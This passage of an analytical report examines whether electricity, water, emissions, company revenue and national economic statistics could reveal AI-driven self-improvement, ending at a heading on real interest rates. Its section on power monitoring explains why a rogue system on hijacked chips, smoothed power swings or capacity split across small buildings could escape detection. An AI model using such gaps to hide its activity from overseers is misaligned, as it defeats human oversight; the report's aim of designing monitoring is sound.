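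Even a perfect conversion would not show who did the computing or why. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI often doesn't know how much of a site each user has.

### Efficiency gains and the rebound effect

Electricity use also understates how quickly computing grows. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, so compute per watt at the leading sites has risen by about 40% a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the leading site can do about ten times as much work as the leading site of a year earlier, on 2.3 times the power. Faster gains in algorithms would not change the power figure.

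The IEA reports that the energy needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. But people are also moving to heavier uses, such as video generation, long reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

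An invented example shows how total energy use can rise even when each query takes less energy. In the first year, a company answers 1,000 simple queries at 1 watt-hour each, for a total of 1,000 watt-hours. In the second year, it answers 2,000 queries at 0.1 watt-hours each, for 200 watt-hours. It also runs ten agent tasks at 100 watt-hours each, 1,000 times as much as a query, which adds another 1,000 watt-hours. The total rises by 20%, to 1,200 watt-hours.

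In economics, the rebound effect is the extra demand that results when greater efficiency makes something cheaper. If the energy per task falls by a factor of *k* and people respond by doing *k*^ε times as many tasks, total energy use changes by a factor of *k*^(ε − 1), where ε measures how strongly demand responds.

| ε | Tasks after a tenfold efficiency gain | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls to 0.32 of its old level |
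| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | Rises to 1.6 times its old level |

The third case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. AI could easily be another example. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks, and ε was about 1.2.

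However, that figure doesn't measure the rebound effect, because cheaper use caused only part of the increase. People also used AI more because the models got better and more people had heard of them, and some of the electricity went into training. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much people would have used the same models at the old cost.

The rebound can also occur in AI research. If a better model halves the energy that each research agent needs, a company may run twice as many agents and do twice the work with the same electricity. If it runs four times as many, its electricity use doubles. An observer who knew only the company's power consumption could not tell whether that increase came from more research or more customers.

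### Water and emissions

Water and emissions are further removed from computation than electricity is, and published figures differ widely in what they include.

| Estimate | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| US data centres, direct water use, 2023 (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) | About 66 billion litres | Water consumed at the sites, mainly for cooling |
| US data centres, indirect water use, 2023 (same laboratory) | About 800 billion litres | Water consumed in generating their electricity |
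| World data centres, yearly water use (IEA, 2025) | About 560 billion litres | Cooling, power generation and chip manufacture |
| World data centres, yearly emissions (implied by the IEA's projection) | About 175 million tonnes | Generating the electricity they use |

The American total is larger than the IEA's total for the whole world, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. The laboratory probably counts water that evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs, which is a large amount per kilowatt-hour. Combining the two figures would not give a valid trend.

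Water use at a site depends mainly on how the operator cools it. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the cooling towers in Omaha would evaporate around 7.6 million litres a day at full capacity. Colossus 2 has more than four times as much computing power to cool, but its air-cooled equipment needs little water for cooling. Air cooling generally takes more electricity, so a company that switched to it would use less water and more power for the same computation. Water use might also rise because of a hot summer, without any increase in computation.

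The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of global power-sector emissions. Making the chips and constructing the buildings would add to this. In its November outlook, the IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, while data centres' electricity use doubles.

Emissions depend on the source of the power at least as much as on the amount of computing. A data centre that draws a steady gigawatt uses 8.8 TWh a year. Generating that much electricity typically emits about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide with coal, 3.5 million with gas and very little with wind. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA expects coal to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres by 2030, gas about 60% for US data centres and renewables about 70% for EU data centres. Moving the same computation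 to another country could therefore change its emissions greatly.

Tom's Hardware reports that renewable sources make up nearly half of the electricity data centres contract to buy, but coal and gas generate close to 60% of what they use. A company that calculates its emissions from its contracts can therefore report a fall in a year when its sites burn more gas. Emissions figures are necessary for climate policy, but they add almost nothing to electricity data as evidence of self-improvement.

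### When the grid sets the pace

Companies can order chips faster than utilities can build power lines. According to the IEA, the data centres planned in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would together need far more power than the local grids can support at peak, but developers won't build all of them. Renewable power plants take one to five years to complete, and transmission lines can take several times longer.

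Plans are a poor guide to future consumption. By August 2026, the IEA had counted about 180 GW of proposed gas plants with links to US data centres, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. In an earlier report, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030, and found that builders had broken ground on about a fifth of the US projects. The two counts cover somewhat different plants, but the gap between them is very large. Developers also apply for more grid connections than they need. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state.

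Where the grid is the limit, growth in electricity use mostly measures how fast utilities can connect new sites. A pause on connection approvals, such as the one in Texas in 2026, could keep electricity use flat even if AI research were speeding up. The backlog of projects might then connect within a few months, which could be mistaken for an acceleration.

Limited access to power slows data center growth, but unevenly. SpaceXAI had the first part of its earlier Memphis site running within four months of the arrival of mobile gas generators, while developers in some US markets waited more than five years for a grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for AI campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power off the grid. But gas turbines are also scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site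 generation is necessarily faster at scale.

A power shortage would slow a self-improvement loop that kept needing more chips. It would have much less effect on a loop that made better use of existing chips, and might even push researchers to work on efficiency, because that would be the only way left to grow.

### Whether power data could reveal a loop

Construction gives early warning of new computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so observers can see many months ahead how much power a company intends to use. This evidence would come too late to detect a self-improvement loop in software.

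The amounts involved are also too small to stand out. In the earlier illustration for OpenAI, research agents accounted for 1.5% of the company's spending on compute. If they drew a similar share of the power at a site the size of Colossus 2, they would use 14 MW. Doubling their number would add 14 MW, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for the site. A single rogue system would probably be even harder to notice, since a thousand hijacked chips of the same kind would draw only about 2 MW.

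Monitoring electricity use would often produce false alarms. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the year the IEA examined. That growth is enough to explain a steep rise in electricity use without any change in how the providers do research.

Very detailed power records might reveal somewhat more than total electricity use. The IEA reports that the server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then wait for each other, which would produce a regular pattern that an inspector with a fast meter inside the site might recognise. But operators are installing batteries that smooth out these swings and would hide them from a meter at the grid connection. Even detailed records would probably look much the same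 for AI agents doing research as for agents working for customers.

The data are easier to get than those for most other indicators. Anyone can buy satellite images, and Epoch AI publishes its methods and results. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research company SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites listed are in the United States, and many data centres under 100 MW are missing. A developer therefore could not easily hide a gigawatt campus, but might be able to spread the same capacity over 20 smaller buildings without being noticed.

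### Reporting rules and an ecological trigger

The European Union has the most detailed reporting rules. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use, water use, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy each year. This threshold covers data centres far smaller than those Epoch AI tracks. But the EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals, and the rules do not require operators to report AI separately from other computing.

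The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the known or estimated energy consumption of each model, rather than of each building. They can base the estimate on the computing power they used. They must give the documentation to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. If the AI Office released the figures, they would help outsiders check estimates of training compute. But the figures cover finished models, so they would reveal little about the experiments that take up most research compute, or about the agents that run them.

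The main proposals for monitoring AI research don't set a level of electricity use, water use or emissions at which regulators would start to suspect self-improvement. None of the 14 metrics from Chan, Padarath and colleagues covers energy, water or emissions, and neither does the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for.

There are good reasons to leave out a trigger based on electricity use. A trigger at 25% yearly growth in the electricity use of AI-focused data centres would have gone off in 2025, when customer demand was enough to explain the rise. The AIDE² loop ran on small fixed budgets and would not have set off any trigger based on national electricity use. Algorithmic progress per kilowatt-hour of research would be a more useful measure than any level of electricity use, but after adjusting for better chips, it is much the same as progress per unit of experiment compute.

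## Company spending and revenue as indicators

The money that pays for chips, buildings and power plants can form its own feedback loop. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys compute and pays staff to produce the next model. This loop is slower than a software loop, which could run on chips a company already has, because it has to pass through customers, capital markets and chip factories. But it leaves a much larger public record.

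### How long one round takes

The best evidence on timing comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it in October 2026 and listed on 19 November.

| Step | Delay | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Better model to revenue | Under six months | Models released since April brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue |
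| Revenue to new capital | About five months for a listing | Confidential draft in June, shares sold in November |
| Capital to working compute | 12 to 18 months | How far ahead it usually books most of its capacity |
| Compute to next model | Several months | Length of a frontier training run |

OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the revenue share, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* gives the booking period. A full round would take two to three years if each step started only after the previous one finished.

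Companies shorten the cycle of spending and revenue by ordering compute before they have the sales to pay for it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing raised another $107.3 billion. Its ability to make the later payments depends on growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company that bought compute for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold would go bankrupt.

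OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has published figures consistent with the loop. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports that the company's compute rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 while annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion, so both slightly more than tripled. However, selling an unchanged model to three times as many people would produce the same figures.

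### What the companies report

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build most of the data centres. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), they made $207 billion in AI-related capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their guidance for the full year comes to nearly $750 billion. Listed companies report their total capital spending every quarter, so the totals are reliable, but they don't directly show how many chips the companies bought. Meta raised its budget in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

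Revenue figures for the two leading AI developers vary much more in quality.

| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue, 2024 | $3.7 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI | Revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI | Run rate, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | Press report |
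| OpenAI | Run rate, September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | S-1 |
| Anthropic | Run rate, late May 2026 | $47 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | S-1 |
| Anthropic | Run rate, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Amended S-1 |

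The journalist Ed Zitron explains in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that he obtained OpenAI's accounts and that the Financial Times independently verified them. US rules require audited annual accounts in an S-1 but accept unaudited figures for later quarters, so Anthropic's 2025 total is more reliable than its 2026 quarterly figures.

### How a run rate can exaggerate

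A run rate is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. If sales grow steadily by a factor *G* during a year, the run rate at the end of the year exceeds the revenue booked in that year by a factor of *G* ln *G* / (*G* − 1). This factor is 1.4 when sales double and 2.6 when they grow tenfold. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 as $9 billion, about twice what the company booked that year. The gap comes from fast growth and doesn't imply that the run rate was wrong. Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May equals $11.75 billion a quarter, close to the $11.56 billion that the company then booked.

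A single unusual month can distort a company's run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company sells $1 billion a month until November and $3 billion in December, when yearly contracts renew, it books $14 billion for the year but can advertise a run rate of $36 billion.

People can also misread a correct run rate. In late September, several outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, but within two weeks the reported figure was almost $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that OpenAI had told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied this to August's figure of $40 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) dates the 70% growth from the start of the third quarter, when the base was lower. Booked revenue of $6.7 billion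 in the second quarter implies a base somewhat above $27 billion, and adding 70% to $29 billion gives about $50 billion.

A source quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) instead attributes the higher number mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners, then records the partners' cut as a cost, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. Reuters calculated that deducting partners' fees would lower Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 by about 8% if partners take 16% of each sale. Based on the $2.7 billion rise in partner fees in the S-1, the reduction would be at least 17%. Comparing each company with its own past is therefore safer than comparing it with its rival.

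### Growth from two dated values

The yearly growth factor between any two values is the later value divided by the earlier one, raised to the power 12/*m*, where *m* is the number of months between them.

| Figures compared | Growth over the interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, December 2025 to May 2026 | 5.2× | 53 |
| Anthropic's revenue, first to second quarter of 2026 | 2.4× | 36 |
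| Anthropic's revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.5× | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12.3× | 12 |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 3.5× | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's run rate, December 2025 to September 2026 | 2.5× | 3.4 |
| Capital spending of the four builders, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.8× | 1.8 |

Anthropic's growth factor can be 53 or 4.6, depending on the dates compared. The twelvefold yearly figure is accurate but doesn't show that growth slowed sharply over the summer.

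In the spring, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. He asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or fall back towards OpenAI's pace once it had less market share left to win. The third-quarter slowdown suggests it will fall back, though one quarter is weak evidence.

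It is also unclear why growth slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a run of poorly received models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic says it lacked the compute to meet demand. It bought $5 billion of short-term compute that quarter at well above its usual cost, which it is unlikely to have done if demand had been falling. But OpenAI grew 70% in the same months, so customers switching supplier probably also contributed to the slowdown.

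### Does revenue outgrow spending?

AI companies' spending is self-reinforcing if each round produces models good enough that their revenue can fund a bigger round, in which case revenue should grow faster than costs. This differs from an ordinary boom, in which more customers buy much the same product, and from a bubble, in which investors pay for sales growth that never arrives.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, the company had about 66% of its revenue, or roughly $10.8 billion, left after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. It spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Customers could therefore have paid for all of Anthropic's research compute,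 which is necessary for a loop in which revenue from AI funds the research that improves it. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, and revenue per dollar fell to about $1.71.

The 85% margin on serving customers makes the business look more self-sufficient than it is, because accountants class making new models as research and leave it out of the margin. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, much of that research is a running cost. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of the research spending as a running cost would reduce the margin to 55.5%.

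OpenAI's position is weaker. Jacobs writes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the cost of AI is rising even faster than the technology is scaling. That is true in dollars, as costs rose by about $21.5 billion in 2025 and revenue by $9.4 billion, but revenue grew faster proportionally, 3.5-fold against 2.7-fold. If both growth rates continued, revenue would overtake costs in about four years.

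Spending is clearly ahead of revenue at the companies that build the data centres. Capital spending rose 83% in a year, while Amazon's cloud sales rose 39%. Google's cloud sales doubled, but Google, Amazon and Meta all had negative cash flow. Builders have to pay for chips before anyone can rent them, so spending would run ahead of revenue for a year or two in both a healthy loop and a bubble. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave the builders with a negative cash flow of about $163 billion. They will need outside money to spend that much, whether the cause is a healthy loop or a bubble.

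### Price per token and price per completed task

If AI or anything else is improving the software, a fixed task should get cheaper. Providers charge by the token, but customers care about finished work. The cost of a completed task is the price per token times the tokens per attempt, divided by the success rate. An invented example shows how the measures can disagree:

| | Older model | Newer model |
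|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| AI cost per completed task | $4.00 | $5.56 |
| Same, with $10 of human checking per attempt | $24.00 | $16.67 |

The newer model costs half as much per token as the older one, but its AI cost per completed task is 39% higher because it uses more tokens to reason. The newer model is cheaper per completed task when the total includes the cost of having a person check every attempt.

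Evidence on the cost of completing a task conflicts. *The Price of Progress* found that longer reasoning can cancel out falling prices, but Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and says its margins are unchanged. These are the seller's own claims. To check them, an outside test would have to hold each model to the same tasks and quality standard, and count every token and failed attempt.

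Changes in chip rental prices also make company spending and revenue harder to interpret. Todd notes that rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. If a company paid 30% more for chips and cut the price of a task by 40% at the same margin, the task would have to use less than half as much chip time. The rise in rental prices is itself ambiguous, because Todd expects them to climb towards the value of the work that AI can do, but an ordinary shortage would raise them too.

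### From salaries to AI agents

A company that replaces researchers' labour with AI should spend a growing share of its research budget on compute. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Its headcount grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The faster growth in compute could reflect a shift from salaries to AI, but it could just as easily reflect larger training runs, because the compute figure includes both training and the company's own use of Claude. Pay per employee may also have risen, in which case spending on salaries grew faster than headcount.

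The revenue, loss and compute figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* imply that compute fell from about 71% to 53% of Anthropic's operating costs. Fees to cloud partners grew sharply over the same period, so the fall doesn't indicate how the company does research. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, but it is no better a guide, because strong demand for a product would raise it even if AI did none of the work. A useful indicator would be spending on internal AI agents compared with the research payroll.

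### Revenue as a forecasting marker

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue as one marker of how fast AI is advancing. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but businesses are unlikely to keep paying for one that doesn't help them.

Anthropic's revenue has also exceeded its own forecast. In 2025 the company forecast $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, and it booked more than twice that in nine months.

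Revenue growth of 3.4-fold or tenfold a year has recent precedents, but neither rate is likely to last long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue to reach 10% of today's world output. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, and OpenAI's September run rate total about $118 billion a year, or 0.1% of the $118 trillion world economy. Reaching 10% would take two years at tenfold growth and just under four at 3.4-fold.

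Subsidised prices can inflate sales without any gain in capability. In 2024, Anthropic's gross margin was reportedly minus 94%, meaning it paid $1.94 in server costs for every dollar of sales. Its margin has since risen to 85%, so a general subsidy is unlikely to explain its growth in 2026, but other companies still sell below cost. Elon Musk said in November that the cost of serving xAI's Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to TheZvi.

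Suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and others bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the listing. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on chips, the chip company books $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The developer's revenue doesn't change, so these deals distort the sales of chip and cloud companies more than those of AI developers.

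Republic World's *OpenAI Financials Leaked* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, which owns part of it, roughly $17.2 billion in 2025. That was $4 billion more than OpenAI's revenue, so investors must have funded some of Microsoft's sales. Suppliers that own stakes in AI companies also profit when those companies' valuations rise. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in one quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

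Finally, sales depend on marketing and on how many firms have adopted AI. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs grew fivefold in 2025, faster than its revenue. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier while its total revenue grew about 13-fold, so they account for roughly two thirds of the increase. They may have bought more because Claude improved, or because they gave the same tools to more staff. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other developers training models on Claude's answers.

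Revenue reflects only what companies choose to sell. OpenAI cancelled the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, so however capable the model is, it will add nothing to sales unless the company releases it. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could speed up that research a great deal while its revenue stayed on trend.

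## Tests for AI-driven growth in the whole economy

Company accounts cover only the firms that build AI or supply it. If AI were making the whole economy grow faster, national statistics on output, productivity and income should eventually show it. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, developed the best-known tests for this and published them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). He uses "singularity" to mean that rapid growth in information technology and AI crosses some boundary, after which economic growth keeps accelerating. A draft with the same title (Nordhaus, 2017) applies six tests to American data and counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

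### Why substitution matters most

The cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but that alone doesn't make an economy grow quickly. Most production also takes labour, energy and materials, so the effect depends on how easily cheap computing can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose information capital, meaning computers and software, becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. At an elasticity of 1.25, firms use 1.25% more of it per worker, so its share of their spending rises. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, and its share falls.

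In Nordhaus's model, output *Y* depends on labour *L* and on effective capital *AK*, which is the quantity of information capital *K* times its efficiency *A*. He counts all other inputs as part of labour. A standard formula for this kind of economy, with an elasticity of σ, is:

*Y* = [0.3(*AK*)^ρ + 0.7*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The 0.3 is an illustrative value that gives capital 30% of income at the start, when *AK* and *L* both equal 1. The table holds labour fixed and increases effective capital. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes *Y* = (*AK*)^0.3 · *L*^0.7.)

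| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100× the capital | Capital's share of income | Output with 10,000× the capital | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.42× | 0.4% | 1.43× | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 4.0× | 30% | 16× | 30% |
| 1.25 | 6.5× | 52% | 117× | 73% |
| 2 | 14× | 81% | 940× | 98% |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can't rise by more than 43%, because labour is scarce and computers can't replace it. Above 1, capital earns a growing share of income, and each further improvement in capital adds more to growth.

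Growth can then accelerate without any change in the rate of innovation. Once capital earns nearly all income, output is roughly proportional to *AK*. Suppose people save 20% of output, each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, and capital doesn't wear out. Capital then grows by 6% a year. If efficiency improves by 10% a year, each unit produces about 3 units of output a year after 24 years, and capital grows by about 60% a year at the same saving rate.

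Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, a constant saving rate, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and efficiency that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. This long delay is expected, because at that elasticity capital's share rises from 30% to 80% only when effective capital per worker has grown about 70,000-fold. At an elasticity of 2, the same rise would require an 87-fold increase.

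By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though workers receive a vanishing share of income. By contrast, in Robin Hanson's 2001 model of economic growth with machine intelligence, wages rise at first because machines make workers more productive, but may fall as fast as computer prices once machines can do most jobs. Wages alone are a poor test because either outcome is compatible with very fast growth.

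Nordhaus's mechanism also doesn't require AI to do research, because *A* improves at a constant rate. A positive result would therefore show that capital was replacing labour across the economy, not that AI was improving itself.

He also considers whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more on the goods that improve fastest. This could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry. In American data, the shift in spending has instead lowered growth slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

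### Six tests and their latest readings

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six tests and adds several indicators. The lab updates this Transformation Tracker monthly and classifies the evidence for explosive growth as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong. The table compares the 1 July 2026 update with Nordhaus's 2017 results.

| Test | Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's 2017 draft | Stanford tracker |
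|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out |
| Productivity | Growth rate rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong |
| Capital-to-output ratio | Rises at an accelerating rate | Negative | Left out |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Positive, but over 100 years away | Two mild, one strong |
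| Unmeasured productivity | Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | Negative | Left out |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, and he reached the same conclusion in the published version. He calls it tentative in that version's opening pages, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces.

**Substitution.** Nordhaus estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American business from 1948 to 2014 at 1.08 if he assumes that technical progress favours neither input, and at 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias. The first value would eventually produce runaway growth and the second stagnation, so the most important number in the model is also among the least certain. He found more substitution for information capital than for capital in general, but his estimate for computers was only 0.6 between 2000 and 2015. The Stanford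 lab leaves this test out because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.

**Productivity** is usually measured as total factor productivity, which grows when output rises by more than changes in labour and capital can explain. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The Stanford lab has found no change from recent levels.

Some economists think AI is already raising productivity. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), observed that output in information and communication industries had risen while employment in them fell, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup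 in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Their conclusion seems safer for the economy as a whole, because Brown's evidence covers only one group of industries.

**Capital's share of income.** Capital income is all income except pay for labour, so it includes rent on housing and some income from owners' own work. When Nordhaus ran his tests, capital's share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the share is about 80%. But this projection assumes a constant pace, and in his model the rise can speed up as capital accumulates faster. The projected date is therefore weak evidence against an earlier singularity.

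**Capital-to-output ratio.** Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to grow faster and faster relative to output. Instead, the ratio fell by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012, although information-processing equipment alone grew by 3.9% a year relative to output. The Stanford lab leaves this test out because it's unclear which way the ratio would move. It might rise at first, if companies buy a lot of equipment before automation raises output, then probably fall as each unit of capital produces more and more.

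**Information capital's share.** Software, research and other intellectual property grew from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, while information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012. The Stanford lab now finds that information-processing equipment has risen back to its share of the early 2000s and that software has grown relative to research, and it counts both as mild evidence. Software and research together are also a growing share of business capital, which the lab counts as strong evidence. A boom in data-centre construction can raise the equipment share whether or not the computers replace any workers.

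**Unmeasured productivity.** If statisticians underestimated how quickly computers improve, an airline that used computers would appear to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus looked for such jumps in 1987–2014 data on industries outside information technology and found no general acceleration in productivity.

This check misses gains that go directly to consumers. Nordhaus puts consumers' technology purchases at 2.5% of GDP, so underestimating productivity growth in them by 10% a year would lower measured national growth by 0.25 percentage points, not the 0.025 he calculates. That is about a quarter of measured productivity growth at the time, but still far from a singularity. The lab plans to add a version of this test later.

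Among the tracker's other indicators, output growth, labour productivity and total energy use are neutral, and electricity generation is mild. Two more indicators measure the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labour, counting the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work. One indicator covers electronics and the other covers the industry with the highest share, and both are neutral. These two are perhaps the tracker's closest measures of a feedback loop, although the loop would be in manufacturing rather than AI research.

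### How the tracker reaches its verdicts

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight trend with persistent random fluctuations to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and compares them with the actual average over the past year. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations is strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

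The simulations are centred on the trend's value in 2010, not its projected value today. Suppose an indicator stood at 40% in 2010 and has kept rising by 0.4 points a year, the same rate as before. By 2026 it is at 46.4%. If its normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 3.2 standard deviations above its 2010 value and counts as strong evidence, even though it never sped up. The lab does this deliberately because it also regards a persistent trend as evidence. It describes both of its current strong readings as continuations of a historical upward trend, so neither shows an acceleration.

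Some positive readings would also occur by chance. If all 12 indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 values, each would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong reading, so on average 2.4 would be positive. In July, six were positive, four mildly and two strongly. Chance alone would not usually produce that many if the indicators were independent, but several of them overlap.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. In its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), seven indicators showed no evidence in May, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The later change was in real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild. An earlier version of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, called the Takeoff Tracker, warned that its indicators were consistent with takeoff but "not necessarily proof" of impending explosive growth.

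### Real interest rates as a forecast

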